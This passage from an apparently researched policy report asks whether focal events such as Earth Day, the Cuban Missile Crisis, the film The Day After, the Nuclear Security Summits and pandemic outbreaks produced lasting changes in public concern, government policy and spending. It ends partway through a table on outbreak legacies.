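All the evidence comes from one day's weather. Rain falls over large areas at once, and that day it fell mostly on the Northeast and the northern plains, so the hundreds of counties are not independent tests. To check whether the results could be a coincidence, Hungerman and Moorthy repeated the analysis with rain on other April days from 1968 to 1990. Rain on few of those days predicted the later outcomes as strongly as rain on Earth Day did, and rain on 22 April in other years had no consistent effect. These checks make it unlikely that the whole result is due to chance.

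The sizes of the effects are harder to believe. To show that rain reduced participation, the economists used a 1973 survey of 1,300 young adults, of whom only 48 recalled joining a demonstration or protest in 1970. With 4 mm more rain, the share who recalled taking part was just under one percentage point lower. The same amount of rain moved average attitudes by about 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 3. If that whole change came from the one person in a hundred whom the rain kept away, each of them would have had to move by about five points, but the largest move possible on this scale is two.

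The survey probably missed much of the participation because it asked about demonstrations, so someone who spent the day cleaning a river bank might have answered no. The respondents were also in their last year of high school in 1965, so they were too old to be at school on Earth Day. Rain may also have spoiled events for people who did attend, or reduced coverage in local newspapers. If none of this explains the estimated effect on attitudes, the estimate is too high.

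The carbon monoxide result raises a similar problem. People who had been under 20 on Earth Day made up about a quarter of drivers in 1975, so the economists calculate that if only this group changed its behaviour, its emissions would have had to differ by about 30% to produce that year's 8% gap. They think this is possible because the average car's emissions fell by 40% between 1970 and 1975. But the 8% is the estimated effect of a typical difference in rainfall, not of Earth Day as a whole, and it is hard to see how a light shower could have changed young people's driving so much.

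The effect on babies is also surprisingly large for such a small change in air quality, and the economists found no reliable effect on birth weight. The study is better evidence that the first Earth Day had some lasting local effect than that the effect was as large as estimated.

### How a single day could have lasted

A commemorative day can have lasting effects by leaving behind organisations and people who keep working, as may have happened in Albion, a small city in Michigan. On Earth Day, a geology student named Walt Pomeroy led residents in clearing a stretch of the Kalamazoo River that the city wanted to turn into a park. The park still exists, and the city opened a recycling centre afterwards. Pomeroy founded a federation of more than 100 student environmental groups and later became a regional vice president of the National Audubon Society, a conservation group. Hungerman and Moorthy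 acknowledge that he might have had the same career without Earth Day.

The survey provides some evidence that Earth Day affected communities as well as individuals. Among people under 20 in 1970, the effect was about as large for those who had since moved within their state as for those who had stayed in the same city, though many of the movers had presumably spent Earth Day somewhere else. Perhaps local newspapers and officials had become greener and influenced newcomers, or people with green views chose to live in places that shared them. The data cannot separate these explanations.

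This is the closest the study comes to examining elites, and they are local ones. The study could not have detected a change of mind in Congress or the White House, because that would have affected wet and dry counties alike. Its findings might still be relevant to later leaders, since someone who was 15 in 1970 turned 50 in 2005, but nobody seems to have tested whether Earth Day influenced the generation that went on to hold office.

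### What did Earth Day do in Washington?

The order of events suggests that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Clean Air Act of 1970 were already likely before the first Earth Day, which often gets credit for them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1969 | An oil well blows out off Santa Barbara, California, and oil covers nearby beaches |
| September 1969 | Nelson announces a national "teach-in" on the environment for the following spring |
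| 1 January 1970 | President Nixon signs the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies assess the environmental effects of major projects |
| February 1970 | Nixon sends Congress a 37-point environmental programme, including stricter rules on air pollution |
| 22 April 1970 | Earth Day |
| 29 April 1970 | An advisory council recommends that Nixon create a single environmental agency |
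| June 1970 | The House of Representatives passes a clean air bill with one vote against |
| September 1970 | The Senate unanimously passes a much stronger version |
| December 1970 | The Environmental Protection Agency opens, and Nixon signs the Clean Air Act |

The advisory council had been working for months before it delivered its proposal a week after Earth Day, so the day cannot have had much influence on the proposal. Congress also had to deal with air pollution in 1970 because the funding it had authorised in a 1967 law was running out. Nelson thought of Earth Day after visiting Santa Barbara in the summer of 1969, so any effect the day had on Congress was partly an effect of the oil spill there.

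Earth Day is more likely to have strengthened the Clean Air Act than to have caused it. The Senate's bill required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by 1975, which went well beyond what Nixon had proposed. Senators had just seen millions of voters turn out for Earth Day. But Edmund Muskie, the senator in charge of the bill, had other reasons to toughen it. He was likely to run against Nixon in 1972, and in May 1970 a group led by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had publicly accused him of being soft on polluters.

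The organisers also kept working after the day was over. They founded Environmental Action, which named a "Dirty Dozen" of members of Congress with poor environmental records and campaigned against them that autumn. Seven of the twelve lost. Some would have lost anyway, but the campaign gave other politicians a reason to take the issue seriously even if they had forgotten the events of April.

The effect in Washington could easily have been larger than the local effect. Average carbon monoxide levels fell by about 2.8 parts per million between 1970 and 1988, and the Clean Air Act was one of the main reasons. If Earth Day strengthened the law enough to cause 5% of that fall, its effect through the law would exceed the effect of a typical difference in rainfall. But there was only one Congress and one first Earth Day, so the effect in Washington can't be measured with a comparison like the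 one between counties.

### Does repeating the day help?

Nelson's team planned Earth Day as a single event, and few Americans marked it again until 1990. That year Denis Hayes, who had coordinated the first one, organised a worldwide revival that he estimated drew 200 million people. Earth Day has been an annual event since.

The rain study covers only the first Earth Day, which was new, filled schools and streets, and had almost no successor for twenty years, so it does not show that annual repetition works. Later Earth Days have involved most people much less. Using surveys from 2002 to 2014, Hungerman and Moorthy found that rain seems to reduce environmental volunteering on these days too, but they did not test whether that changes anything later.

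An annual day can still be useful as a date for holding other events. The UN opened the Paris Agreement for signature on Earth Day, 22 April 2016, and 174 countries and the European Union signed it that day. They had already agreed on the text in December 2015, so Earth Day gave them an occasion to sign but wasn't the reason they signed.

### What reviews of health awareness days found

Health campaigners have used annual days more than anyone else. A US government calendar for 2014 listed nearly 200 health awareness days, weeks and months. Jonathan Purtle and Leah Roman searched the medical literature and found 74 articles that mentioned awareness days, according to Drexel University's *Today is [Insert Health Issue Here] Awareness Day*. Only five evaluated a day's impact, and none of those concerned a day in the United States. Purtle argued that awareness days could do more good if they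 promoted specific policies, since people's health depends heavily on things they cannot change alone, such as lead paint in rented housing.

Researchers who have looked for effects have mostly found brief ones. *Using Google Trends to assess the impact of global public health days* examined internet searches in Central and South America. Only some of the days increased searches for their subject, and the increases were brief. The study raises the possibility that yearly surges add up to a large gain in awareness, but search data cannot show whether people remember anything they found.

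Breast Cancer Awareness Month in the United States is the main exception. A 2009 systematic review, *Interventions to promote cancer awareness and early presentation*, found good evidence that it led to more diagnoses at an early stage. Purtle and Roman probably missed this evidence because they searched for "awareness day" and the campaign lasts a month. The campaign asks people to do something specific, which may be why it had a measurable effect. But more early diagnoses are not necessarily a benefit. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns in its guide *Awareness Events* that such campaigns can lead healthy people to have unnecessary tests and treatment.

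The World Health Organization (WHO) runs many commemorative days and has struggled to tell what they achieve. Its executive board heard in 2019 that there were no standard methods for measuring their results. Independent evaluators later examined 11 campaign days and two campaign weeks for WHO's *Evaluation of Global Health Days 2019-2023* (2025). They concluded that the campaigns reached wide audiences and helped with visibility and partnerships, but that WHO did little to assess their long-term impact. They recommended a process for suspending or ending days that do not work. HIFA's *Evaluation of Global Health Days 2019-2023* (2025), a comment from a health information network, questions whether WHO has the power to end a day.

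The evidence above concerns the public, but one study of legislators suggests that awareness measures may appeal to them partly because they are easy to support. *Longitudinal policy surveillance of state obesity legislation in California, 1999–2020* found that 52% of the obesity bills and resolutions that passed were about raising awareness, compared with 16% of those that failed. A resolution on awareness costs little and offends hardly anyone. These figures are a reason not to count the creation of an awareness day as a sign of serious concern, although they do not show that legislators passed awareness measures instead of stronger ones.

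### Two UN days for emerging risks

The United Nations describes international days as occasions to educate the public and "to mobilize political will and resources". By that standard, its two days on catastrophic risks should affect governments as well as the public.

The UN General Assembly created the first of these days during the COVID-19 pandemic. *International Day of Epidemic Preparedness* (2020), a resolution adopted without a vote on 7 December 2020, set the day for 27 December, the birthday of the microbiologist Louis Pasteur. The preamble of the draft resolution warns that without international attention, future epidemics could be worse than past ones. The operative part only invites governments and others to mark the day with education and awareness-raising. Voluntary contributions have to cover the cost, and no government has to report on what it did or how prepared it is.

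The date is also bad for reaching politicians, because two days after Christmas many parliaments are in recess and many newsrooms have few staff working. Nelson's team, by contrast, picked a date when students would be in school and no major event would compete.

The International Day for the Total Elimination of Nuclear Weapons has a better date, 26 September, when many leaders and foreign ministers are in New York for the General Assembly's annual debate. The Assembly created the day by resolution in December 2013, after a high-level meeting on disarmament that September, and holds a meeting to mark it every year. But the United States, Britain and France, three of the governments with the most power over nuclear weapons, voted against the resolution. It also called for a UN conference on nuclear disarmament by 2018, which did not take place.

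The UN has also held ceremonies on the date for countries to sign or ratify the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Signing and ratifying are real decisions, but a ceremony may affect only when a government makes them, and none of the signatories has nuclear weapons.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of either day's effect on leaders' concern, on budgets or even on news coverage. The nuclear day would be fairly easy to study by counting mentions of nuclear disarmament in parliaments and newspapers in late September, before and after 2014. Because the Assembly's debate took place at the same time of year in both periods, a larger rise after 2014 would suggest that the day drew extra attention. Counts from October and November would show whether any of that attention lasted.

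## What did nuclear crises, films and summits change?

Within a year of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union made two agreements, and both countries were still keeping them ten years later. Attempts to make leaders take nuclear weapons more seriously have had mixed results. A 1983 television film about nuclear war changed few Americans' views on policy, and historians disagree about its effect on President Reagan. Four summits between 2010 and 2016 helped remove dangerous nuclear material from many countries, but progress slowed after they ended. A treaty banning nuclear weapons has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

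### Why did the missile crisis leave Americans less afraid?

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on television on 22 October, and six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) collects polls from before, during and after the crisis.

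| Date of poll | Americans who named Cuba as the country's most important problem |
|---|---|
| August 1962 | under 2% |
| 20–25 September 1962 | 24% |
| 19–24 October 1962 | 25% |
| November 1962 | 31% |
| September 1963 | 3% |

Most of the rise in concern came before the public knew about the long-range missiles, because Kennedy and the press had been discussing the Soviet build-up in Cuba since early September. Concern stayed above 20% until March 1963 but had almost disappeared six months later. It still lasted far longer than newspapers' extra coverage of a climate conference.

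The crisis also seems to have reduced fear of nuclear war. In September 1961, after a confrontation over Berlin, 53% of Americans expected another world war within five years. In April 1963 only 24% did, one of the lowest figures of the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers interviewed people in two Illinois communities between 27 October and 4 November 1962. During the previous week, 65% had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout, compared with 28% that spring. Yet 45% said the crisis had made war less likely, and only 28% said more likely. Many of these interviews probably took place after the settlement, when people were relieved.

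The two leaders had learned during the crisis that a message between Washington and Moscow could take hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 their governments agreed on a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline", which opened at the end of August. Also in August, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

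The ideas for a hotline and a test ban both predated the Cuban missile crisis. American diplomats had proposed the hotline in spring 1962, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over tests since 1958, while their citizens worried about radioactive fallout. The main obstacle was how to inspect for underground tests. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a treaty that left those tests out. The Soviet Union refused, but accepted much the same terms a year later. The crisis is an obvious explanation for the change, and it fits Kingdon's theory well, because the proposal was ready when the politics shifted. But Khrushchev had other reasons too. He had just finished a large series of tests, and he was quarrelling with China, which wanted its own bomb.

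Ten years after the crisis, both agreements were still working. Leaders had used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, and in 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links. None of the three countries that negotiated the test ban ever tested in the atmosphere again. But a near-disaster can convince leaders that a danger is serious without convincing them to disarm. Over the same ten years, the Soviet stockpile of warheads roughly quadrupled. Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev had lost power by the end of 1964, and the new Soviet leaders seem to have concluded from the crisis that they needed more missiles.

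Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, notes that the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the earlier period includes almost three years without any tests. But his evidence that the public lost interest is strong. In 1959, 64% of Americans called war, especially nuclear war, the nation's most urgent problem, though only 19% expected a world war within five years, according to Smith. By 1965, only 16% named war. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons fell steeply after 1963. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up.

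The theory of "psychic numbing" holds that people suppress thoughts of a danger too terrible to face. Boyer finds it incomplete because it cannot explain why concern rises in some years and falls in others. He gives reasons more specific to the period. The treaty looked like the first step towards disarmament, and underground tests produced no visible mushroom clouds and much less fallout. Officials were promising a golden age of nuclear electricity. Nuclear strategy had also become the business of a few experts whose vocabulary outsiders could hardly follow, similar to what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. The Vietnam War then gave peace activists a more urgent cause.

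Some of the activists also believed that the danger had passed, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. If so, a partial success reduced the attention that campaigners needed to win a larger one. But governments kept negotiating despite the lack of public interest. They opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, and the two superpowers signed their first limits on missiles in 1972.

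### What did *The Day After* change?

Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s, as relations between the superpowers worsened and the United States prepared to put new missiles in Western Europe. American campaigners called for a "freeze", in which both sides would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze in polls, though a similar share doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. Hundreds of thousands marched in New York that June. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution, but the Senate rejected it that October.

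At the end of October, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues added to the alarm by announcing that smoke from burning cities could block out sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter" in which crops would fail. Powell writes in a thesis on the subject that they put publicity ahead of normal scientific review. Their main paper did not appear in a journal until 23 December. Other scientists soon calculated that the cooling would be milder, but more recent models have again suggested that a large nuclear war could cause a global famine.

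On 20 November the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a film about the destruction of Kansas City and the slow deaths of people in the nearby town of Lawrence. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012). Freeze campaigners had obtained copies months earlier and prepared viewing parties, discussion guides and a manual for giving interviews. One campaigner said that ABC was doing $7 million of advertising for their issue. Conservatives feared that viewers would panic. The broadcast was close to an ideal staged event because it combined a huge audience and a known date with an organised movement that had a specific proposal.

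Two groups of researchers measured the film's effects. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports a telephone survey of random national samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some called before the film and some after it. Views on armaments and nuclear war changed little. The only surprise was a small patriotic rally in opinion that helped Reagan. The researchers also examined calls and letters to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll, probably the same survey, in which support for a nuclear freeze was unchanged.

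Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) found larger effects in *Fallout From The Day After* because they asked about different things. They surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. By the second survey, people were thinking more about nuclear war and felt less likely to survive one and less able to help prevent it. Even so, more of them intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

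Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity, which is plausible because news coverage of the film was hard to avoid. But the survey had no comparison group that missed the publicity, and the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast. If the second interviews took place after the walkout, it could explain some of the increase.

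The two studies are compatible, because Americans may have thought about nuclear war more and felt worse about it without changing their minds about what the government should do. Viewers could take the film as a reason to keep a strong arsenal as a deterrent or to freeze it, depending on which policy they already supported. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, encouraged viewers to see it as a case for deterrence in an interview that ABC broadcast straight after the film.

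Neither study followed people long enough to measure a lasting shift. Six months later, journalists found some high school students who said the film would influence how they voted, and others who had tired of the subject within days.

### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the public did. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983), written the same day, is a rare record of a president's private reaction to a focal event. He called the film "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". But he concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that nuclear war never happened.

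By 18 November, Reagan was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda in his diary and writing that his administration would use it to argue for its existing policy. In the same entry, he described a "most sobering" military briefing on what the United States would do in a nuclear attack. He also wrote that Soviet leaders were so afraid of being attacked that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended to attack.

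In *The Day After*, Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. In January 1984 Reagan did give a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, which he had called an "evil empire" ten months earlier. But Overpeck found no immediately noticeable effect on foreign policy, because Reagan went ahead with the new missiles in Europe. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had ordered faster work on missile defence, partly because of what he learned that autumn. He had announced that programme in March 1983, so any influence the film had on it reinforced a policy he already supported.

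A rival explanation is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons and took place between the private screening and the November diary entry. Some Soviet officers may have mistaken it for preparations for a real attack. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the Soviet reaction was on the president's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. On 16 November Reagan discussed a direct channel to Moscow with Shultz. The exercise fits this timing better than the film does. But McFarlane was speaking in 2009, 26 years later, and historians still dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were. We cannot tell from the diary how much each experience mattered, and they may have reinforced one another.

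In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the new ones in Europe. The case for crediting the film, the freeze movement and the European protests is that they made voters and allies demand negotiations, and that Reagan came to see nuclear war as something he personally had to prevent. Gorbachev later said that models of nuclear winter had been an important stimulus for him. His account is some evidence that a scientific warning reached a leader who controlled the weapons, though leaders have reasons to describe their motives this way.

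The timing makes it doubtful that the film had a direct effect. Reagan had proposed eliminating the main missiles on both sides in November 1981, two years before the broadcast. The biggest change between then and 1987 was in the Soviet leadership. Gorbachev took power in 1985 and was willing to accept much deeper cuts than his predecessors. Supporters of the missile deployment argue that he had a reason to bargain only because NATO deployed the missiles despite the protests. The European protests may still have influenced the 1981 proposal, because allied governments wanted to show their voters that they were trying to negotiate.

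In *Living with the Bomb*, Page and Ogilvie-White (2020) similarly think that public action in general may have helped start some negotiations but had disappointing results in limiting arsenals. The sociologist Meyer calls the times activists made officials deal with nuclear weapons "modest wins" that took extraordinary effort.

By 1993, ten years after the film, the INF missiles were gone and the world's stockpile of warheads was falling quickly from its 1986 peak of about 70,000. The end of the Cold War explains most of that fall much better than the film does. The freeze campaign had merged with another group in 1987 and lost most of its influence. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of violating it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, lapsed in early 2026, as L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise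 in deployed nuclear weapons* reports.

### How the Nuclear Security Summits worked

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Obama called nuclear terrorism the most immediate and extreme threat to global security. Terrorists would find it very hard to make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials needed for a bomb, but they might steal some from a poorly guarded research reactor. Obama set a goal of securing all vulnerable material within four years and invited other leaders to a summit in Washington in 2010. More summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. These meetings are probably the closest parallel to the AI summits, since in both cases a few governments started a series of summits about a danger that had not yet caused a catastrophe, and relied on voluntary promises.

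The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* (2023) describes how the promises worked. At every summit, countries agreed on a communiqué that encouraged various steps but required none. Individual governments also made specific pledges, known as "house gifts", such as returning a stock of uranium or converting a reactor to a safer fuel, and reported on their progress at the next summit. In 2010, 30 countries announced 67 measures, about 80% of which they completed before the Seoul summit.

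From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets", on subjects such as smuggling and transport. These let willing governments go further than the communiqué, which needed everyone's agreement. There were 13 joint statements in 2012 and 21 in 2016.

This design addresses two weaknesses of summits. Officials had a deadline every two years, and leaders who had made public promises had to explain to the same colleagues at the next summit what had happened to them. Each leader also appointed a senior official, called a "sherpa", to prepare the meetings, so someone in each government was responsible for the subject between summits.

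The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) gives the host's own figures for the results:

- Governments made more than 260 national pledges at the first three summits and carried out over three-quarters of them.
- They removed highly enriched uranium and plutonium, or confirmed that they had diluted the uranium, at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. The material was enough for over 150 nuclear weapons.
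- More than 80 countries ratified a 2005 amendment that strengthened the main treaty on protecting nuclear material, which brought it into force in May 2016.

Ukraine pledged in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, enough for about four bombs. The last of it left the country in March 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea.

Some of this would have happened without the summits. The United States had been removing such material from other countries for years, and governments chose their own pledges, so they could promise what they already planned to do. The Arms Control Association's list of accomplishments for the 2014 summit includes the conversion of 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium into fuel for American power stations, which the two countries had agreed on in 1993. The amendment is better evidence that the summits had an effect, since it was five years old at the time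 of the first summit and still far short of the ratifications it needed. It still came into force two years later than leaders had hoped at Seoul.

The summits also dealt only with civilian material, and most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military programmes, so the nuclear-armed states had to give up little. At about 25 kilograms of uranium per weapon, enough for 150 weapons is less than 4 tonnes, or about 0.2% of the roughly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material that existed worldwide. That percentage understates the benefit, because a thief needs only one badly guarded building, and the summits reduced the number of buildings holding the material.

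### Did progress last once the summits stopped?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, has graded countries on nuclear security since 2012. Its indexes are the best available test of what happened after the last summit. *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (Holgate, 2020) reports that countries improved substantially between 2012 and 2018, but that progress then slowed sharply, with fewer countries raising their scores and a smaller average improvement. Holgate suggests that attention waned without the summits. She was the American sherpa for the summits, so she had reason to think well of them, though the scores rest mostly on laws, regulations and other public information.

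In the next edition, the median score of countries that hold weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, the first fall NTI had recorded, according to its *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security*. The 2026 index came out ten years after the final summit. In it, the United States, which founded the summits, dropped 10 points, the largest fall for any country between editions, according to NTI's *What the data shows* (2026). Russia dropped 7 points. NTI blames the American fall partly on three executive orders in 2025 that weakened the independence of the nuclear regulator.

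However, only 8 of the 22 countries that hold weapons-usable material got worse between 2023 and 2026, while 10 improved and 4 stayed the same. The average score fell by only about 0.2 points, and NTI revises its criteria for each edition, so small changes may not mean much. NTI also names 12 countries that have taken over some of the leadership, including Britain, Canada, Japan and Ghana.

The number of countries with material follows a similar pattern. NTI ranked 32 countries in its first index, according to Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012), and 22 in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* reports that only two have eliminated their material since 2016, so the other eight or so must have done it in the previous four years or so, during the summits.

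Nobody can tell from one series of summits how much of the progress they caused, or how much of the later slowdown came from their ending. The countries that found it easiest to give up their nuclear material probably did so first, and nine of the 22 that still have it have nuclear weapons, so progress would have slowed even if leaders had kept meeting. COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine also took up diplomats' time and damaged cooperation, though the slowdown had begun by 2020, before the invasion and before the pandemic could have affected much of the data.

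The results that lasted best were those that did not depend on continued attention. A country that has shipped out its last highly enriched uranium would have to make a deliberate and expensive decision to get more. The amended treaty is still in force, though 47 countries have not ratified it. The leaders also left a contact group to keep the sherpas' network going and plans for five existing organisations and programmes, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the IAEA raised the status of its nuclear security office and that summit pledges steadily increased the office's funding.

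Progress was weakest among the governments that control most of the material. The nine nuclear-armed countries average 54 points in the 2026 index, compared with 76 for the other 13 holders. Part of this gap exists because NTI deducts points for having a lot of material at many sites. But Russia has also made enough new material since 2023 for more than 300 weapons. The material removed through the summits could have supplied about half that many. Russia stayed away from the 2016 summit, and leaders never held another at which they could have asked it to report.

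### A ban treaty without the nuclear-armed states

While the security summits avoided military weapons, another group of governments tried to prohibit them. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria each hosted a conference on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons. Doctors, scientists and relief organisations explained what a nuclear explosion would do to a city, how it could disrupt the climate and food supplies, and why no emergency service could cope. Attendance rose from 127 governments in Oslo to 158 in Vienna.

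The organisers wanted to shift the discussion from military strategy to human suffering, a subject on which a diplomat from a small country could speak with as much authority as one from Washington. They also moved it to a forum where nuclear-armed states had no veto. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to start negotiations, and in July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it. The treaty bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined.

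By Baumgartner and Jones's standard, this looks like a major success. A new image of the problem attracted new participants, who broke the experts' monopoly and created a law within five years of the first conference. Few events in environmental policy have led so directly to a treaty.

But none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations or has joined the ban treaty. The five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers refused to attend the Oslo conference, and only two of them, the United States and Britain, sent official delegations to Vienna. Most of the governments that voted for the ban had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so joining required little change in their defence policies. The conferences may have greatly increased concern among elites in these countries without affecting the people who decide how many warheads exist.

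The number of warheads available for use has since risen for nine years in a row, reaching 9,745 at the beginning of 2026, 473 more than in 2017, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The treaty may have prevented a larger increase, but no nuclear-armed government has credited it with a reduction.

Supporters reply that the treaty works slowly, by making nuclear weapons less respectable, and that voters in nuclear-armed democracies may eventually demand a change. In a 2019 YouGov survey, 49% of American respondents favoured abolition along the treaty's lines, according to PeaceVoice, which distributes commentary by peace advocates. But such support may not lead to pressure on leaders, because most people can dislike nuclear weapons for years without giving them much thought, as in the 1970s.

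Campaigners also point to the 1997 treaty on landmines, which influenced the behaviour of some countries that never joined. However, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave that treaty in 2025 because they feared Russia. Germany and Norway, which rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence, sent observers to the first two meetings of the nuclear ban treaty but not to the third, in March 2025. Even these sympathetic governments seem to have moved away from the ban as they felt more threatened.

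Obama needed nuclear-armed governments to take part in the security summits, so he asked for things they could accept, and they left their arsenals off the agenda. The humanitarian conferences focused on the arsenals and lost the participation of the governments that owned them. Campaigners in 1963 did not face quite the same trade-off, because Kennedy and Khrushchev already wanted an agreement and each could order his own government to keep it.

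## Why does concern about pandemics fade after each outbreak?

Concern fades partly because governments fund their response to an outbreak with emergency money, which stops when the emergency ends, and partly because voters give politicians little credit for preparing for the next outbreak. But concern does not fade completely. Most of the major outbreaks since 2003 led to a law or an organisation that still exists, and at least one regular budget is much higher than it was before COVID-19.

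Experts have complained about this pattern for years. A 2017 World Bank report, quoted in Think Global Health's *Avoiding Health Spending Panic and Neglect*, described the world's approach to pandemics as one of "panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily on a serious outbreak and stop funding preparedness when news coverage fades. A year earlier, the political scientists Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca had called it a "fear-apathy cycle", according to Duck of Minerva's *Revisiting the Fear-Apathy Cycle in Global Health in Light of COVID-19* (2020).

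### Does spending return to its old level?

If the cycle is real, spending should jump during an outbreak and then return to roughly its old level. Spending did jump in 2014, when Congress voted $5.4 billion for Ebola, and in March 2020, when it passed an $8.3 billion law on COVID-19 two days after members introduced it. Whether spending then falls back varies from one budget to another. The figures below are for US fiscal years and are not adjusted for inflation.

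| Regular US spending | Earlier level | Highest level | Latest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness grants to states and hospitals | under $100 million (2001) | about $1.4 billion (2003) | $894 million (2024) |
| Core budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | $6.5–8 billion (2011–2021) | about $9.2 billion (2023) | $9.2 billion (2026) |
| Global health security, in the foreign aid budget | about $100 million (2020) | $900 million (2023) | $616 million (2026) |

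The preparedness grants grew after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, so the steepest rise in the table came before SARS and had little to do with natural disease. Since 2003 the grants have shrunk by more than a third before adjusting for inflation, and by about 60% after. In 2025 the White House pushed to end the hospital part, according to Healthbeat's *White House calls this 9/11-era fund 'wasteful.'* (2025). But ASPR (2026), the federal agency that runs the hospital part, announced another $240 million for the year from July 2026. Nobody knows how much the grants improve preparedness. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the health department does not track whether states have the abilities it considers necessary, such as large-scale testing for a new pathogen.

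Inflation may already have erased the rise in the CDC's core budget since 2021, without anyone voting to cut it. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) shows that the core budget stayed fairly flat until 2021, rose in 2022 and 2023, and then stayed at about the new level. If it was near $8 billion in 2021, it has grown by about 15% since then, while consumer prices have risen by about 20%. The Trump administration has proposed $5.5 billion for 2027, although part of that drop would come from moving programmes to other agencies. The core budget also covers much besides infectious disease, such as preventing injuries and chronic illness.

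Spending on global health security is better evidence of a lasting shift. According to Devex, a news site on international development, Congress approved $616 million for 2026. That is about six times the 2020 figure, but a third less than in 2023. The administration may not spend all the money Congress approves, and in 2025 it dismantled USAID, the aid agency that had run much of this work.

Outside the United States, the record looks more like steady neglect than a cycle. Think Global Health reports that donors gave about $6.5 billion for pandemic preparedness between 1990 and 2021, less than 1% of health aid. After COVID-19 struck, a panel convened by the G20 group of large economies asked donors for another $15 billion a year for five years. *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that a UN declaration in October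 2026 again put the funding gap at $15 billion a year. The two estimates may cover different things, but they give no sign that the gap has closed.

More money would not necessarily have meant fewer deaths. Think Global Health notes that traditional measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, did not predict how well countries fared against COVID-19, and that trust in government was a better predictor. Researchers who later adjusted for age and uncounted deaths found lower mortality in better-prepared countries, so whether preparedness reduced deaths is still disputed.

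Elections give politicians a reason to neglect preparedness. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Their data mostly concern storms and floods, but the incentive should be at least as strong for pandemics, which are rarer, because a politician who pays for a stockpile may leave office long before anyone needs it.

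### What each outbreak left

The table lists the main legacies of five outbreaks. Bird flu is there because it changed policy even though it never became a pandemic.

| Outbreak | Still in place in 2026 | Lapsed or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–2004 | International Health Regulations of 2005 | Most countries missed the 2012 deadline for building the capacities the rules require |
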